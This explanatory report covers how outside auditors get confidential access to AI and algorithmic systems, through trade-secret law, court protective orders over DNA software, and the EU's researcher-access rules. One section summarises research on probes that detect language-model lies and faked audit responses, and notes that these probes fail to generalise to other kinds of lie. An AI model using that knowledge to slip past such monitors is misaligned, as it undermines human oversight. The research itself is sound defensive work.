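# Vetted-researcher access to confidential information about deployed AI systems

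## What outside auditors need to see, and why companies keep it secret

Companies that build AI systems hold most of the information about how those systems work, including source code, training data, internal test results, and logs of what users typed and how the system responded. Outsiders who want to check a system often need some of this material, but the companies often regard it as a trade secret. Vetted-researcher access is one way around this problem. The company that built the system, called the developer, shows the information to selected outsiders, who agree to keep it confidential and publish only their findings. These outsiders, called evaluators, may be academics, experts in a lawsuit, a regulator's staff, or firms that test AI for a living. An auditor is an evaluator who checks a system or its developer against a stated claim or standard.

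When a teenager writes to ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, about a plan for suicide, how often does the alert meant for the parents go out?

An outsider can test a chatbot's safeguards by opening an account and posing as a teenager. *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported that Common Sense Media, a child safety group, tested ChatGPT for Teens extensively and found failures in five key areas. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026), published the same week, covered a report on the alerts to parents. Tests can establish that an alert sometimes fails, but not how often, because the failure rate depends on what real teenagers write and a tester's script is not a sample of that.

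OpenAI holds the records that would settle the matter. An auditor would want a sample of real conversations, lists of the conversations the safeguard flagged and the alerts sent, and any internal test of how many cases the safeguard misses. Notes from human reviewers would also help, though Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the volume.

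OpenAI publishes some figures from real traffic. In October 2025, it estimated that 0.15% of users have conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent, according to Health Tech World's *ChatGPT discloses data on users exhibiting suicidal ideation or psychosis symptoms* (2025). That is about 1.2 million people, based on the 800 million weekly users that chief executive Sam Altman cited. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* also estimated that replies short of the company's own standard had become 65% to 80% less frequent across a range of mental-health topics. This relative reduction is consistent with very different current rates. If 10% of replies used to fall short, 2% to 3.5% still do; if 40% did, 8% to 14% still do. An auditor would need the sampled conversations and the graders' labels to check the reduction.

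### Four kinds of access

The usual terms for kinds of auditor access come from *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024). Casper, Ezell and colleagues took "black-box", "grey-box" and "white-box" from security and software testing, and added "outside-the-box".

Black-box access lets an auditor only send inputs to a system and observe its outputs. The auditor can run a standard set of test questions, write hostile prompts by hand, or use a program to search for inputs that cause bad behaviour. These methods can prove that a failure exists, but they can't prove that there are none, because there are far too many possible inputs to try. The auditor also can't tell whether a refusal comes from the model or from a separate filter in front of it. And a developer who knows the test questions can train the model to pass them without fixing the underlying flaw.

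White-box access lets an auditor read a model's weights (the numbers that training sets) and activations (the intermediate values it computes while processing an input), and train the model further. The auditor can make attacks stronger by calculating which change to an input will do the most damage. Further training on a few examples can bring back a harmful ability that the developer had only suppressed. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that may flatter its users' politics. The only evidence black-box tests can provide that it doesn't is a collection of conversations without such flattery. If an auditor with white-box access finds that the model's internal values contain no information about whether the user is conservative or liberal, that is much better evidence, because the model would need this information to match its answers to the user's politics.

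Grey-box access lies in between and gives auditors a partial view of the model, such as the probability it gives to each possible next word. A developer can also give auditors what Casper and colleagues call "de facto white-box" access, which lets them run any white-box procedure on the developer's servers but not copy the weights.

Outside-the-box access covers information about how a system was built and how it is run, including code, documents, training data, deployment details, internal test results, and conversations with staff. It helps auditors find the causes of a system's problems. For example, an auditor who learns that the people rating a model's answers during training came from one narrow group knows which biases to test for. Researchers who could inspect widely used training datasets found hateful, sexual and child-abuse material that others had overlooked. Auditors can also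 learn from internal test reports what the developer knew and what it did next, which they could not learn by studying the model.

Outside-the-box access neither includes the other kinds of access nor is included in them. In Casper and colleagues' comparison, someone with only outside-the-box access cannot run any test questions. Even someone with ChatGPT's full weights would not know how many parents received an alert.

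### How much extra access buys

Casper and colleagues based their argument on a survey of techniques, without measuring how much better an audit gets as access widens. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) measured that improvement for three narrow tasks.

Goyal and colleagues start with a property of a model that an auditor wants to know, written ψ. The auditor obtains information S from the model and feeds it to a small neural network h, called a probe, which returns an estimate h(S). Three resources limit the probe. Access, ℓ, ranges from the model's output alone, to its raw scores, to its hidden layers, the successive stages of its internal calculation. Data, n, is the number of queries. Compute, p, is the size of the probe. Goyal and colleagues trained probes for every combination and recorded the best score, P(ℓ, n, p). They then connected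 the combinations that score equally well, like contour lines on a map. Where a line runs from much access and few queries to little access and many queries, an auditor can trade one resource for the other. P is a lower bound on the achievable score, since a better method might score higher with the same resources.

The first task was to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups of people. Across 1,650 small classifiers, more queries cut the error by 0.04 to 0.10 as long as the probe was reasonably large. More access cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03, which makes sense because the gap can be calculated from the model's outputs alone.

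In the second task, a dishonest developer answers the auditor's query with the model's response to some other input. The probe is judged by the probability that it ranks a random faked response as more suspicious than a random honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Black-box access failed here, since auditors who saw only the model's yes-or-no prediction stayed at about 0.5 however many queries they made. Seeing the model's raw score added 0.08 on average, seeing the last hidden layer added another 0.06, and seeing the layer nearest the input added 0.05 more.

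The third task, scored in the same way, was to detect lies by four large language models. Giving the probe access to one hidden layer added 0.13 to the score on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. The probes averaged 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers, slightly worse than the 0.92 they reached with 100 transcripts and one layer. With 3,000 transcripts and one layer, they reached 0.98. But these probes had trained on only one sort of lie, in which the model was instructed to deceive. Even with full access and the most data, the average fell from 0.99 on that sort to 0.67 on others, and on one it was near chance. More access sometimes lowered the scores on these other lies, plausibly because the probe learned features specific to the lies it trained on.

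The right amount of access depends on what the auditor wants to find out, and a company that refuses to open its model can sometimes offer more queries instead. Goyal and colleagues treat this as room for negotiation. But queries can replace access to the hidden layers only if the auditor knows which queries to send. In the fairness task, Goyal and colleagues drew the auditor's queries from the same population on which they measured the true gap. An auditor of a deployed system usually doesn't know who uses it or what they ask, and that information is in the developer's logs. Goyal and colleagues leave logs and internal documents to later work.

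### What counts as a trade secret

Under the United States Code's *§1839. Definitions* (2021), almost any financial, business, scientific or technical information can qualify as a trade secret if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret. The information must also have economic value because other people who could profit from disclosing or using it do not know it and cannot readily find it out by proper means. Before 2016, the definition referred to "the public" instead of people who could profit from the information. Under the current wording, a training method that every large AI developer knows is not a trade secret, even if the public does not know it.

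Article 2 of the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2016/943 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016) sets a similar three-part test for a trade secret. The information must not be generally known or readily accessible to people in the circles that normally deal with that kind of information. It must have commercial value because it is secret, and its holder must have taken reasonable steps to keep it secret.

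A company can claim a trade secret without the advance examination that a patent office gives an invention, and a court reviews the claim only if there is a dispute. Kilic (2024) argued in *Into Uncharted Waters* that such claims have become easy to make and hard to challenge, so that protection now extends to source code, algorithms, training materials and whole data sets. In Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard*, attorneys say these claims are popular partly because other forms of intellectual property give AI technology little protection.

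A general claim of trade secrecy may not be enough to persuade a court. California's AB 2013 requires developers to post a summary of their training data, covering at least 12 topics. Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the law, arguing in its complaint that its datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public" (quoted in Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law*, 2025). In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case went on. The judge accepted that datasets could be trade secrets, but xAI had not alleged that its own were unique or unusually large, or that it cleaned them in any distinctive way, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026). The ruling is preliminary, and an appeals court heard xAI's challenge on November 18, 2026. The court had published no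 decision ten days later, according to Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026).

### Why telling an auditor is different from publishing

A company can share a trade secret with someone who owes it a duty of confidence, such as a contractor working on its code, without losing legal protection. The US Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v Monsanto* (1984) that owners lose their right to a trade secret if they make it public or disclose it to people with no obligation to protect it. The case concerned safety data that a pesticide maker had given to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA).

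The duty of confidence lets the owner of a secret sue a person who breaches it. Under the United States Code, disclosing a secret without consent is misappropriation if the person learned it under a duty to keep it secret. The EU directive likewise makes it unlawful to disclose a secret in breach of a confidentiality agreement. The directive also treats an auditor's acquisition of a secret as lawful where the law requires or permits it, but any duty of confidence still applies.

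Once confidential information is published, nobody has a duty to keep it secret. Competitors may read and use it, and the owner cannot undo the disclosure, as the directive's preamble acknowledges. A contract therefore doesn't remove every worry a developer might have, because a court can punish an auditor who leaks information but can't make it secret again.

The terms on which a company discloses its secrets also matter. In *Ruckelshaus v Monsanto*, the outcome depended on the legal protection in force when the company submitted each batch of data. From October 1972 to September 1978, the statute explicitly guaranteed confidentiality for trade secrets, and the company could rely on that. For data submitted before or after that period, it could not reasonably expect more secrecy than the law provided at the time. Anyone designing a scheme for auditors therefore has good reason to settle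 confidentiality duties before companies share any documents.

### Four harms that disclosure can cause

Developers tend to give "confidentiality" as a single reason for refusal. It covers at least four different worries, and they call for different answers.

One reason companies keep this information secret is that it could help competitors. A rival who learns how a developer filtered its data or trained its model saves the cost of finding out. Trade-secret law exists to prevent this harm, and a duty of confidence deals with it fairly well, provided the auditor doesn't also work for the rival. Casper and colleagues point out that developers already run this risk with their own staff, since they regularly try to recruit one another's researchers.

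Companies also keep information secret because it could help attackers. Someone who knows exactly what triggers a safety filter can write prompts that avoid triggering it, and someone who steals the weights can train the safeguards away. The victims may be members of the public, so publication would not be safe just because the developer agreed to it. Keeping everything secret doesn't remove the danger, though. Goyal and colleagues note that people have used ordinary query access to break models' safeguards, extract training data and copy a model's abilities.

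Chat logs reveal users' private information to whoever reads them. The Pulitzer Center article begins with a woman who used to feel she was reading people's diaries for a living. Users who confide in a chatbot have not agreed to let an auditor read their conversations, and a contract between the auditor and the developer does not change that. The remedies are to remove names, show only samples or totals, or have researchers work in a secure room from which they cannot take the data. Business customers' documents raise the same problem.

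Companies also keep information secret because it is embarrassing. Suppose a developer's internal memo records that a third of its parental alerts never went out. Publishing the memo would hurt the company, perhaps badly, because customers and regulators would learn of the failure, but no competitor could use the number to build a better product. The US definition of a trade secret requires that information have value because it is kept from people who could profit by it. Going by the statute's wording, a bare record of failure has no such value.

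EU law is slightly less clear. The directive's preamble treats harm to a holder's "business or financial interests" as a sign of commercial value, and a company might argue that bad news does such harm. But Article 2 requires the value to come from secrecy. Article 5 also protects people who reveal misconduct, wrongdoing or illegal activity to protect the general public interest, though that exception would not cover every unflattering fact.

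In practice, the same document often raises all of these worries. A report on a failed safety test may contain the embarrassing result, the prompts that broke the safeguard, and a testing method that a rival would like to have. It is reasonable for the company to remove the prompts and the method, but not the result. A reader who sees only the blacked-out page can't tell which of these was removed.

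### Publish, withhold, or show to a few

A government or a developer can deal with such information in three broad ways, the first of which is to publish it. The Knight Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, defended publication in a brief supporting California's AB 2013. It argued that developers act as gatekeepers of information about their systems and that transparency laws can break their monopoly (*xAI v. Bonta*, 2026). Publication lets anyone check the evidence, but information that is fit for everyone tends to lack detail. AB 2013 requires only a high-level summary, which, as Popular AI observed, an illustrator cannot use to look up a particular drawing.

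A company can withhold the information. Google took a similar position in 2021 when it lobbied the EU over a draft of its AI law, claiming that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than direct access to source code, such as testing inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. The fairness results suggest it may be right for some questions about performance. But withholding information about the parental alerts leaves the public with only what OpenAI chooses to announce.

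A company can instead show the information to selected people. Casper and colleagues argued that they could pose about the same risk of leaks as employees already do, if the company combined remote access, supervised work on its premises, and the confidentiality and conflict-of-interest rules that bind financial auditors. The paper drew on precedents from other industries, at a time when AI had no settled practice of its own.

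The trial judge in the pesticide case seems to have thought that the public, too, could get all the assurance it needed from the EPA's decision to register a product, without seeing the data behind it. The Supreme Court later rejected the company's claim for two of the three periods, but every scheme of confidential access relies on the judge's assumption. It holds only if the right people see the evidence, and see enough of it. Do developers show auditors what they need in confidence? And who should choose the auditors, and by what criteria, when those who understand the material best may have worked for the developer or one of its rivals?

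## Courts: inspecting secret algorithms under a protective order

People in lawsuits often need evidence that someone else holds as a trade secret. A judge can order the holder to disclose it under a protective order, which names the people who may see it and sets conditions they must follow. The judge can punish anyone who breaks those conditions. Companies routinely use protective orders in patent lawsuits, and people who were accused or fired based on the output of secret software have asked for access under the same kind of order.

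### How a protective order works

The details vary between courts. The Appellate Division of the Superior Court of New Jersey described the state's version at length in *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021).

A company that wants to keep information out of a case must first show that the information is a trade secret or otherwise confidential. If it does, the person who wants the information must show a need for it. In a case like Pickett's, the judge considers whether the request has a rational basis (including support from an expert), how specific it is, how the court could safeguard the secret, and anything else particular to the case. Vague requests fail, as in an earlier case about a device that makes three-dimensional images of bullets, where the same court set aside an order to produce the algorithms because nothing concrete on the record showed why the defendant's experts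 needed them.

The two sides then negotiate over who may see the material. Both draft orders in Pickett's case excluded anyone who developed competing software or had a commercial or employment interest in it. Everyone who sees the material agrees to be bound by the order.

The order also sets the conditions of inspection, such as where the material is kept, what the experts may copy, and whether they can run the software or only read it. Anyone who breaks these conditions can face civil or criminal contempt charges, and a lawyer may also lose the licence to practise. Lawyers file any document containing the secret under seal, so the judge can read it but the public can't.

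### State v. Pickett: the source code of a DNA program

In April 2017, two men fired into a crowd in Jersey City, killing one person and wounding a ten-year-old girl. Police arrested Corey Pickett and another man nearby and found two guns and a ski mask along their route. The DNA on the guns was too sparse or too mixed for the state laboratory to interpret, so prosecutors sent the data to Cybergenetics, a Pittsburgh company that makes a program called TrueAllele.

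TrueAllele calculates a likelihood ratio:

LR = P(the mixture, if the suspect contributed to it) / P(the mixture, if an unrelated person did instead)

A high ratio points towards the suspect. TrueAllele linked Pickett, but not the other man, to one of the guns and the mask. New Jersey courts had never ruled on the program, so the judge held a hearing on whether scientists in the relevant fields generally accepted it. Pickett's lawyers asked for the source code before they cross-examined Mark Perlin, the company's co-founder and the state's expert.

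Cybergenetics offered to let the defence expert read the code at a time and place of the company's choosing, with a company representative watching and a video camera running. The expert could not connect storage devices to the computer or bring in a phone or tablet, could take notes only by hand, and had to give the notes to Cybergenetics afterwards. A breach would cost an automatic $1,000,000. The state insisted on this sum even for negligent mishandling of the material, and it wanted the defence to buy insurance with $3,000,000 of coverage.

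The state and the company later dropped the inspection fees and agreed to let the expert keep the notes, but they kept the handwriting rule and the million-dollar penalty. Nathaniel Adams, the defence's software expert, objected that he needed to run the code as well as read it, and to consult biologists and statisticians by email. He didn't believe any expert would accept the liability. The defence also proposed a stand-alone computer, but its draft would have let Adams use the necessary software on it and take screenshots of relevant lines for his report. The draft penalised only wilful violations.

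The trial judge refused access in June 2020, and the Appellate Division reversed the decision in February 2021. The appeal judges noted that a model order from the federal court in Northern California, which handles some of the most valuable patent cases in the world, sets no financial penalty and lets experts print portions of code. They found no case with terms as rigid as Cybergenetics'. Perlin had estimated that a person reading ten lines an hour would need about eight and a half years to read the program's 170,000 lines. The judges saw this as good reason to think that a review with pen and paper would not be meaningful.

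The Appellate Division gave three main reasons why testing the program from outside was not enough. First, a likelihood ratio has no true value to check it against, because it depends on the assumptions in the model, whereas a breathalyser's reading can be compared with a blood test. Second, none of the 36 validation studies the state relied on examined whether the code correctly carried out the published method. Only seven of them were in peer-reviewed journals, and Perlin wrote six of those and advised on the other. Third, other DNA programs had passed validation with errors in them. Adams had inspected New York City's Forensic Statistical Tool (FST) after a federal judge ordered the city to produce its code, and he found that it dropped some DNA locations from the calculation without any notice to the user. The city phased the program out after using it in thousands of prosecutions.

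The court therefore ordered access for the defence to the code and to records of testing, design, bugs and changes. Access to such records is outside-the-box access, as described in the previous section.

The strength of the third reason is in dispute. The Attorney General of New Jersey, in *Brief and Appendix on Behalf of the Attorney General Amicus Curiae*, argued that testing had found the errors and that code review had found none. The brief relied partly on a statement by the makers of STRmix, a rival DNA program whose errors had also influenced the court. Experts had inspected STRmix's code three times and found no fault that affected its performance, although the makers now know that some faults were present at the time. Of 14 known coding errors, the STRmix team found three by investigating unusual results and 11 by calculating intermediate results in parallel.

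That is a fair argument against relying only on reading code, but a weaker defence of Cybergenetics' terms. According to the brief itself, STRmix's makers usually show the code under a confidentiality agreement with similar restrictions, so the three failed inspections might mean either that code review is useless or that people can't find much when they are only allowed to read. Adams had asked to run and test the code, which would have let him do some of the parallel calculation that worked for the STRmix team.

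The trial court in Pickett's case issued a protective order on March 1, 2021, according to *TrueAllele® Source Code*, Cybergenetics' list of rulings. Three days later the state's Supreme Court suspended the process so that prosecutors could ask permission to appeal, and the list records no later decision. The list covers 23 state prosecutions, most of them victories for the company. It mentions a protective order in only two, Pickett's and one in Virginia.

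### What the experts received in the next case

The US District Court for the Western District of Pennsylvania soon followed New Jersey's example. In *United States v. Lafon Ellis* (2021), it ordered Cybergenetics in February 2021 to disclose the code, which the company had said it was unwilling to do. The protective order's terms were broad, covering the code, all the other software the program depends on, development documents, and records of bugs and unexpected results.

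Jeanna Matthews, a computer scientist on the defence team, recalled in *Litigating DNA Software Panel* (2022) that the experts got two computers. One had a working copy of TrueAllele that they could run but not look inside, and the other had source code that they could read but not run. Some files and many of the dependencies were missing, and someone had moved the remaining files out of their folders into one flat collection. The second computer had no build instructions, and its operating system was not one on which the program was normally built.

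The experts therefore couldn't follow Ellis's own data through the code. One of the prosecution's experts agreed that no one could tell from this material which functions had processed the data. The experts also couldn't confirm that the working copy came from the code on the other machine. Prosecutors said that letting them build the program would put the company's secrets at too much risk, but never explained what a working copy would reveal that the code itself did not. The case ended in a guilty plea, without a ruling on whether the code was sound.

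In March 2026, a federal appeals court refused access to the code of TrueAllele, a DNA-analysis program, in a case about an illegally held gun. The program had calculated a likelihood ratio of 11.5 trillion for the defendant, Hunter Anderson. According to the opinion, published on FindLaw as *United States of America v. Hunter Ryan Anderson*, his lawyers did receive the algorithm, use of a computer running TrueAllele, about 27,000 DNA profiles to test it on, and a log of changes to the code. Five unaffiliated programs had also given results similar to TrueAllele's. The judges thought this was enough to test the method, and that the federal rules on expert evidence required no more.

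Anderson had hired one of the experts from the Ellis case. The judges observed that this expert had named no problem from the earlier inspection that tied the defence's general worries about software errors to TrueAllele, and that Anderson had not asked for relief from the Ellis order to present one. They counted both facts against Anderson, in effect treating the only outside inspection before the court as a reason against another. That would be reasonable if the expert had inspected the software properly and found nothing. But he had wanted more access in the Ellis case than he received, and an inspection like the one Matthews described would miss many faults.

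### Houston's teachers and the Wisconsin risk score

A judge can also protect people from a secret algorithm without inspecting it. Houston's school district rated its teachers with EVAAS, a statistical system sold by the company SAS. EVAAS predicted students' progress from their earlier test scores and attributed any difference from the prediction to the teacher. The district could dismiss teachers with low ratings. Seven teachers and their union sued.

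SAS treated its algorithms as trade secrets and did not share them even with the district, according to Courthouse News. The teachers had their scores and limited information from the district, but not SAS's equations, source code, decision rules or assumptions. Their expert testified that nobody could properly challenge a score without that material. The district offered no contrary evidence and conceded that a teacher could not verify or reproduce a score from the information it supplied. It had never audited the scores itself.

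To reproduce one teacher's score, an auditor would need the data behind every teacher's score in the district. The court explained that one wrong score could alter all the others, in a passage that Ravitch (2017) reprinted in *Audrey Amrein-Beardsley Reviews the Court Decision Slamming VAM*.

In *Pickett*, the appeal judges ordered disclosure. In *Houston Federation of Teachers, Local 2415 v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), Judge Stephen Smith of the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas let the teachers' claim of unfair procedure go forward. But he reasoned that the proper remedy would be to end the policy without making SAS reveal its secrets. The district settled that October. *Federal Suit Settlement*, a press release from the national teachers' union AFT, reported that the district agreed not to dismiss any teacher based on a score the teacher could not independently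 test or challenge.

The settlement was probably better for the teachers than an inspection would have been. But nobody outside SAS learned whether the scores were right, and the settlement did nothing for teachers in other districts that used the same system.

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a secret algorithm's risk scores at sentencing, without ordering disclosure of the method. A judge had sentenced Eric Loomis to six years in prison after considering, among other things, his score from COMPAS, a program that estimates an offender's risk of committing another crime. Its maker, Northpointe, would not disclose how the program weighed its inputs. Loomis argued that he could not challenge the accuracy of a score calculated in secret. The court replied that he could check the answers and criminal record used to calculate the score, and that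 the judge had other grounds for the sentence. It did require future reports to warn judges that the maker kept its method secret. Such a warning may make judges more cautious, but they can't use it to determine whether a particular score is too high or too low.

### The EU: the authority sees the secret

In the European Union, people can ask for an explanation of an automated decision before going to court, because the data protection law, the GDPR, entitles them to meaningful information about the logic involved. An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer, known as CK, a contract at €10 a month because she had failed an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. CK asked Dun & Bradstreet for this information, and the company claimed trade secrecy.

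In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in case C-203/22 that a company that believes its explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the information to the data protection authority or court, which then weighs the company's interests against the person's. As LawyersWeek's *CJEU C-203/22 Dun & Bradstreet Austria* reported, a country may not have a law that excludes access as a rule whenever disclosure would compromise a trade secret.

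The authority, rather than the company, therefore decides whether the company's secret outweighs someone else's right, and it can inspect the information first. In New Jersey, the judge had to rule on whether the code was needed without having seen it. But CK has a right only to an explanation, not to an audit. The ruling requires a concise and intelligible account of how the company used her data, and a complicated formula would not satisfy it. An explanation of one refusal can be accurate even if the system treats thousands of other customers unfairly.

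The authority also needs someone who can understand the material. Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access* expected more disputes about when and how companies should consult the authority, and an extra burden on its staff. The New Jersey procedure brings in an expert who works for the person affected, but the EU ruling does not give CK the right to send one.

### Training data in copyright cases

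Copyright lawsuits have brought outsiders closer to AI developers' secrets. In September 2024, OpenAI and a group of authors suing it in California agreed on terms for inspecting its training data. The authors' lawyers and experts would go to OpenAI's office in San Francisco, show identification, sign a confidentiality agreement, and use a secured computer with no internet connection. They could not bring phones, cameras or their own computers into the room. They could take notes, but not copy training data into them.

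The New York Times and other newspapers searched OpenAI's training data in a separate case in New York. Two months after the California agreement, their lawyers told the court that OpenAI's engineers had accidentally erased some of the newspapers' search results. The company recovered much of the data but not the folder structure and file names, so the newspapers could no longer tell from the results where it had used their articles. Their experts had to redo many hours of work. OpenAI disputed this account and blamed a change that the newspapers had asked for. Whoever was at fault, the episode is a good argument for keeping an expert's work on a machine that the developer can't alter.

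The California terms closely resemble those the New Jersey court rejected, but they suit a copyright case better. Matthews points out that experts in intellectual-property disputes usually look for signs of copying, which they can often find by reading and searching. An expert checking whether a system works must run it on particular data and observe the results. An audit agreement copied from a protective order in a copyright case may therefore provide the wrong kind of access.

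Courts can also order companies to disclose users' conversations. In November 2025, a magistrate judge in the New York litigation ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, and a district judge upheld the order in January 2026. An auditor of the parental alerts would want records like these. But the newspapers' experts' task is to look for copied journalism, and the protective order does not let them use the conversations for an unrelated study of suicide.

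### What a judge adds to a voluntary agreement

Under a voluntary agreement, a developer can refuse to show something or stop co-operating when the findings look bad. A court can overrule a refusal, as it did with Cybergenetics in the Ellis case. A judge has leverage even over a company that is not a party to the case, because the court can exclude the testimony of an expert who refuses to co-operate.

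A judge can also compare the developer's conditions with what other companies accept. When Cybergenetics proposed its own terms, it asked for a million-dollar penalty for a breach and for the expert's notes. An evaluator who relies on a developer's goodwill has nobody to appeal to and might sign such terms for lack of an alternative. The court's own penalties are also more suitable, because the threat of contempt deters deliberate leaks without making a careful expert risk bankruptcy over a lost notebook.

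But a judge's order helps only if it is enforced. The order in the Ellis case named the dependencies, but many of them were still missing. While preparing for trial, the defence had to find out what was missing, complain, and persuade a judge that it mattered. There would have been less to argue about if the order had required a working build and named a technical referee to check it.

Courts are also slow. Pickett's lawyers asked for the code in 2019. The parties postponed the argument at least seven times while they tried to agree on terms, and the appeal court did not order access until February 2021, nearly four years after the shooting. The version of TrueAllele used in the case was newer than every validation study the state had cited. An AI developer that releases a new model every few months could replace the one in dispute several times before an expert inspected it.

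The public may learn little even when experts are allowed to inspect an algorithm. The experts can use what they see only for that case, which may end in a plea or a settlement before any ruling. New York's FST is an exception. The Markup's *Powerful DNA Software Used in Hundreds of Criminal Cases Faces New Scrutiny* (2021) recounts how ProPublica, a news organisation, persuaded the federal judge to lift the order on the code and then published the code. But FST belonged to a city agency, which had no product to sell. A judge would probably be less willing to allow publication of code owned by a company with at least ten competitors, as Perlin said his had.

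Most importantly, only parties to a court case can ask for this access. Pickett faced a murder charge, the teachers could lose their jobs, and the newspapers had copyrights to defend. A family harmed by a missed ChatGPT alert might be able to sue and demand the records. A researcher who wants to know how often the alerts fail has no legal claim and so cannot ask a court for the records.

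## The EU Digital Services Act: a legal right of access for vetted researchers

Under the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA), researchers can seek a large online platform's internal data without going to court. The duty to provide it applies to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of its population, once the European Commission (the EU's executive body) has designated them as very large online platforms or search engines. A national regulator vets the researchers and then requests the data on their behalf.

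Article 40, reprinted in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, limits this access to research on "systemic risks" in the EU and on the measures platforms take against them. These risks include harm to elections, children and users' mental health. Most of the procedure is in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU)* (2025), usually called the delegated act, which took effect on 29 October 2025.

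### What voluntary access delivered

Before the DSA, researchers depended on whatever platforms chose to offer. The best-known offer was Social Science One, which Gary King of Harvard and Nathaniel Persily of Stanford set up with Facebook in April 2018, soon after the Cambridge Analytica scandal. Under their plan, a small group of academics would sign confidentiality agreements, learn what data Facebook held, and choose what to make available. Other researchers would then apply to use it, and Facebook would have no right to approve their findings.

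Facebook was slow to deliver the data, citing privacy, and in 2019 the foundations paying for the research threatened to pull out. In February 2020, researchers received data on about 38 million web links that people had shared on Facebook, with random noise added to protect users. The following year, Fabio Giglietto of the University of Urbino noticed that the figures did not match a report Facebook had published. The company had left out about half of its US users, those whose political leanings it could not detect. Researchers had no access to the underlying records, so they found the error only because Facebook had also published overlapping figures.

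A company can also end a voluntary scheme. Twitter, now X, withdrew its free data service for academics in 2023, and Facebook's owner, Meta, closed CrowdTangle, a widely used tool for tracking public posts, in 2024 (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*).

### Applying for TikTok's data

*If at first you don't succeed* (Goanta and Iamnitchi, 2026) describes one of the first attempts to use the new procedure, by two computer scientists and a legal scholar from two Dutch universities. The team wanted to study paid political content on TikTok around Romania's 2024 presidential election. It asked for public posts that TikTok's own research tool did not supply reliably, and for internal material, including posts that users had reported, records of sharing outside the platform, and the guidelines TikTok's staff follow when they enforce its rules.

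The team applied on 28 October 2025, the day the Commission's online portal opened. Every EU country has a Digital Services Coordinator, the regulator responsible for the DSA there. Researchers can apply to the coordinator in their own country or to the one in the country where the platform has its EU base. The Dutch team chose the Dutch coordinator, expecting Dutch administrative law to apply. But a researcher's home coordinator gives only an initial assessment, and the coordinator in the platform's country makes the decision. For TikTok, that is Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, which was responsible for 15 of the 25 services designated at the time, according to its *Researcher survey report* (2025).

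The deciding coordinator has 80 working days to approve or refuse an application. If it needs longer, it must explain why and set a new date. Applicants must meet all seven conditions in Article 40(8), and the delegated act sets out what evidence the coordinator should look for.

| Condition | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Affiliation to a research organisation | Confirmation for every researcher named, such as an employment contract |
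| Independence from commercial interests | A declaration covering interests relevant to the project |
| Disclosure of the project's funding | The funder, amount, nature and duration of each contribution, including grants still under evaluation |
| Ability to keep the data secure and confidential and to protect personal data | A description of the risks and safeguards, backed for example by a letter from the university; for personal data, also the legal basis for using it and an assessment of the risks to the people concerned |
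| Data and time frames that are necessary and proportionate, and results likely to serve the law's purposes | A description of the data and the reasons for needing it, including why any other available source is not good enough |
| Research carried out for the purposes the law allows | A description of the planned research, which must concern systemic risks in the EU or measures against them |
| Free publication of the results within a reasonable period | A commitment from each researcher, subject to data protection law |

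To meet the second condition, applicants must be independent of commercial interests, not merely disclose them, according to Coimisiún na Meán's *Article 40 DSA* (2025), a set of answers to applicants' questions.

The Irish regulator refused the Dutch team's application on 19 February 2026 after finding that it failed five of the seven conditions. The researchers worked full-time at their universities, but they had not proved their affiliation because they sent documents in a language the regulator could not accept. Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access* specifies English or Irish. The regulator also wanted more information about their independence, their security measures, their need for the data and the periods requested, and what they would publish given data protection concerns.

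A refused team can apply again, and the language mistake would be easy to correct. The other failures are more worrying for future applicants, because the team had followed the data-management standards that had won its members research grants. Goanta and Iamnitchi concluded that they should have treated the application as a legal procedure and involved their universities' lawyers and security staff from the start.

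### The request and the method of access

When an application succeeds, the coordinator grants vetted status for that project only and sends the platform a "reasoned request". This request specifies the data, the start and end dates of access, and how the researchers will access the data. The coordinator publishes an overview on the portal so other researchers can see what it has approved and on what terms.

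The platform may have to send the researchers a copy of the data. For more sensitive material, the coordinator can require a secure processing environment, a system where researchers analyse data without taking it away. The platform or another organisation may run this environment, but the operator must document that it logs access and provides enough computing power for the project. Researchers propose a method of access in their application, and platforms publish their own suggestions, but the coordinator does not have to follow either.

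These rules address some of the problems that experts faced in court, such as Cybergenetics' pen-and-paper terms. Under the delegated act, a platform may not restrict researchers' use of standard analytical tools in a way that hinders the research, unless the coordinator's request explicitly allows it. The platform must also provide any information researchers need to understand the data, such as explanations of each field, records of changes and documents describing the system's architecture. A similar requirement would have helped the experts in the Ellis case, who received code with no instructions for building it.

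The coordinator still has to know what a complete delivery would contain. A platform could mistakenly leave out half its users, as Facebook did, without anyone noticing. The required documentation should make such errors easier to spot, but the delegated act does not require anyone to check a delivery against the platform's original records.

### When a platform claims a trade secret

Under Article 40(5), a platform has 15 days after receiving the request to ask for changes. It can do so only if it does not have access to the data, or if providing the data would create "significant vulnerabilities" in the security of the service or the protection of confidential information, especially trade secrets.

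The platform must also propose another way to provide the data, or other data that would be sufficient for the research. This makes it harder for the platform to refuse access entirely by citing trade secrecy. According to the delegated act's preamble, commercial objections may likewise justify stricter conditions but not an automatic refusal.

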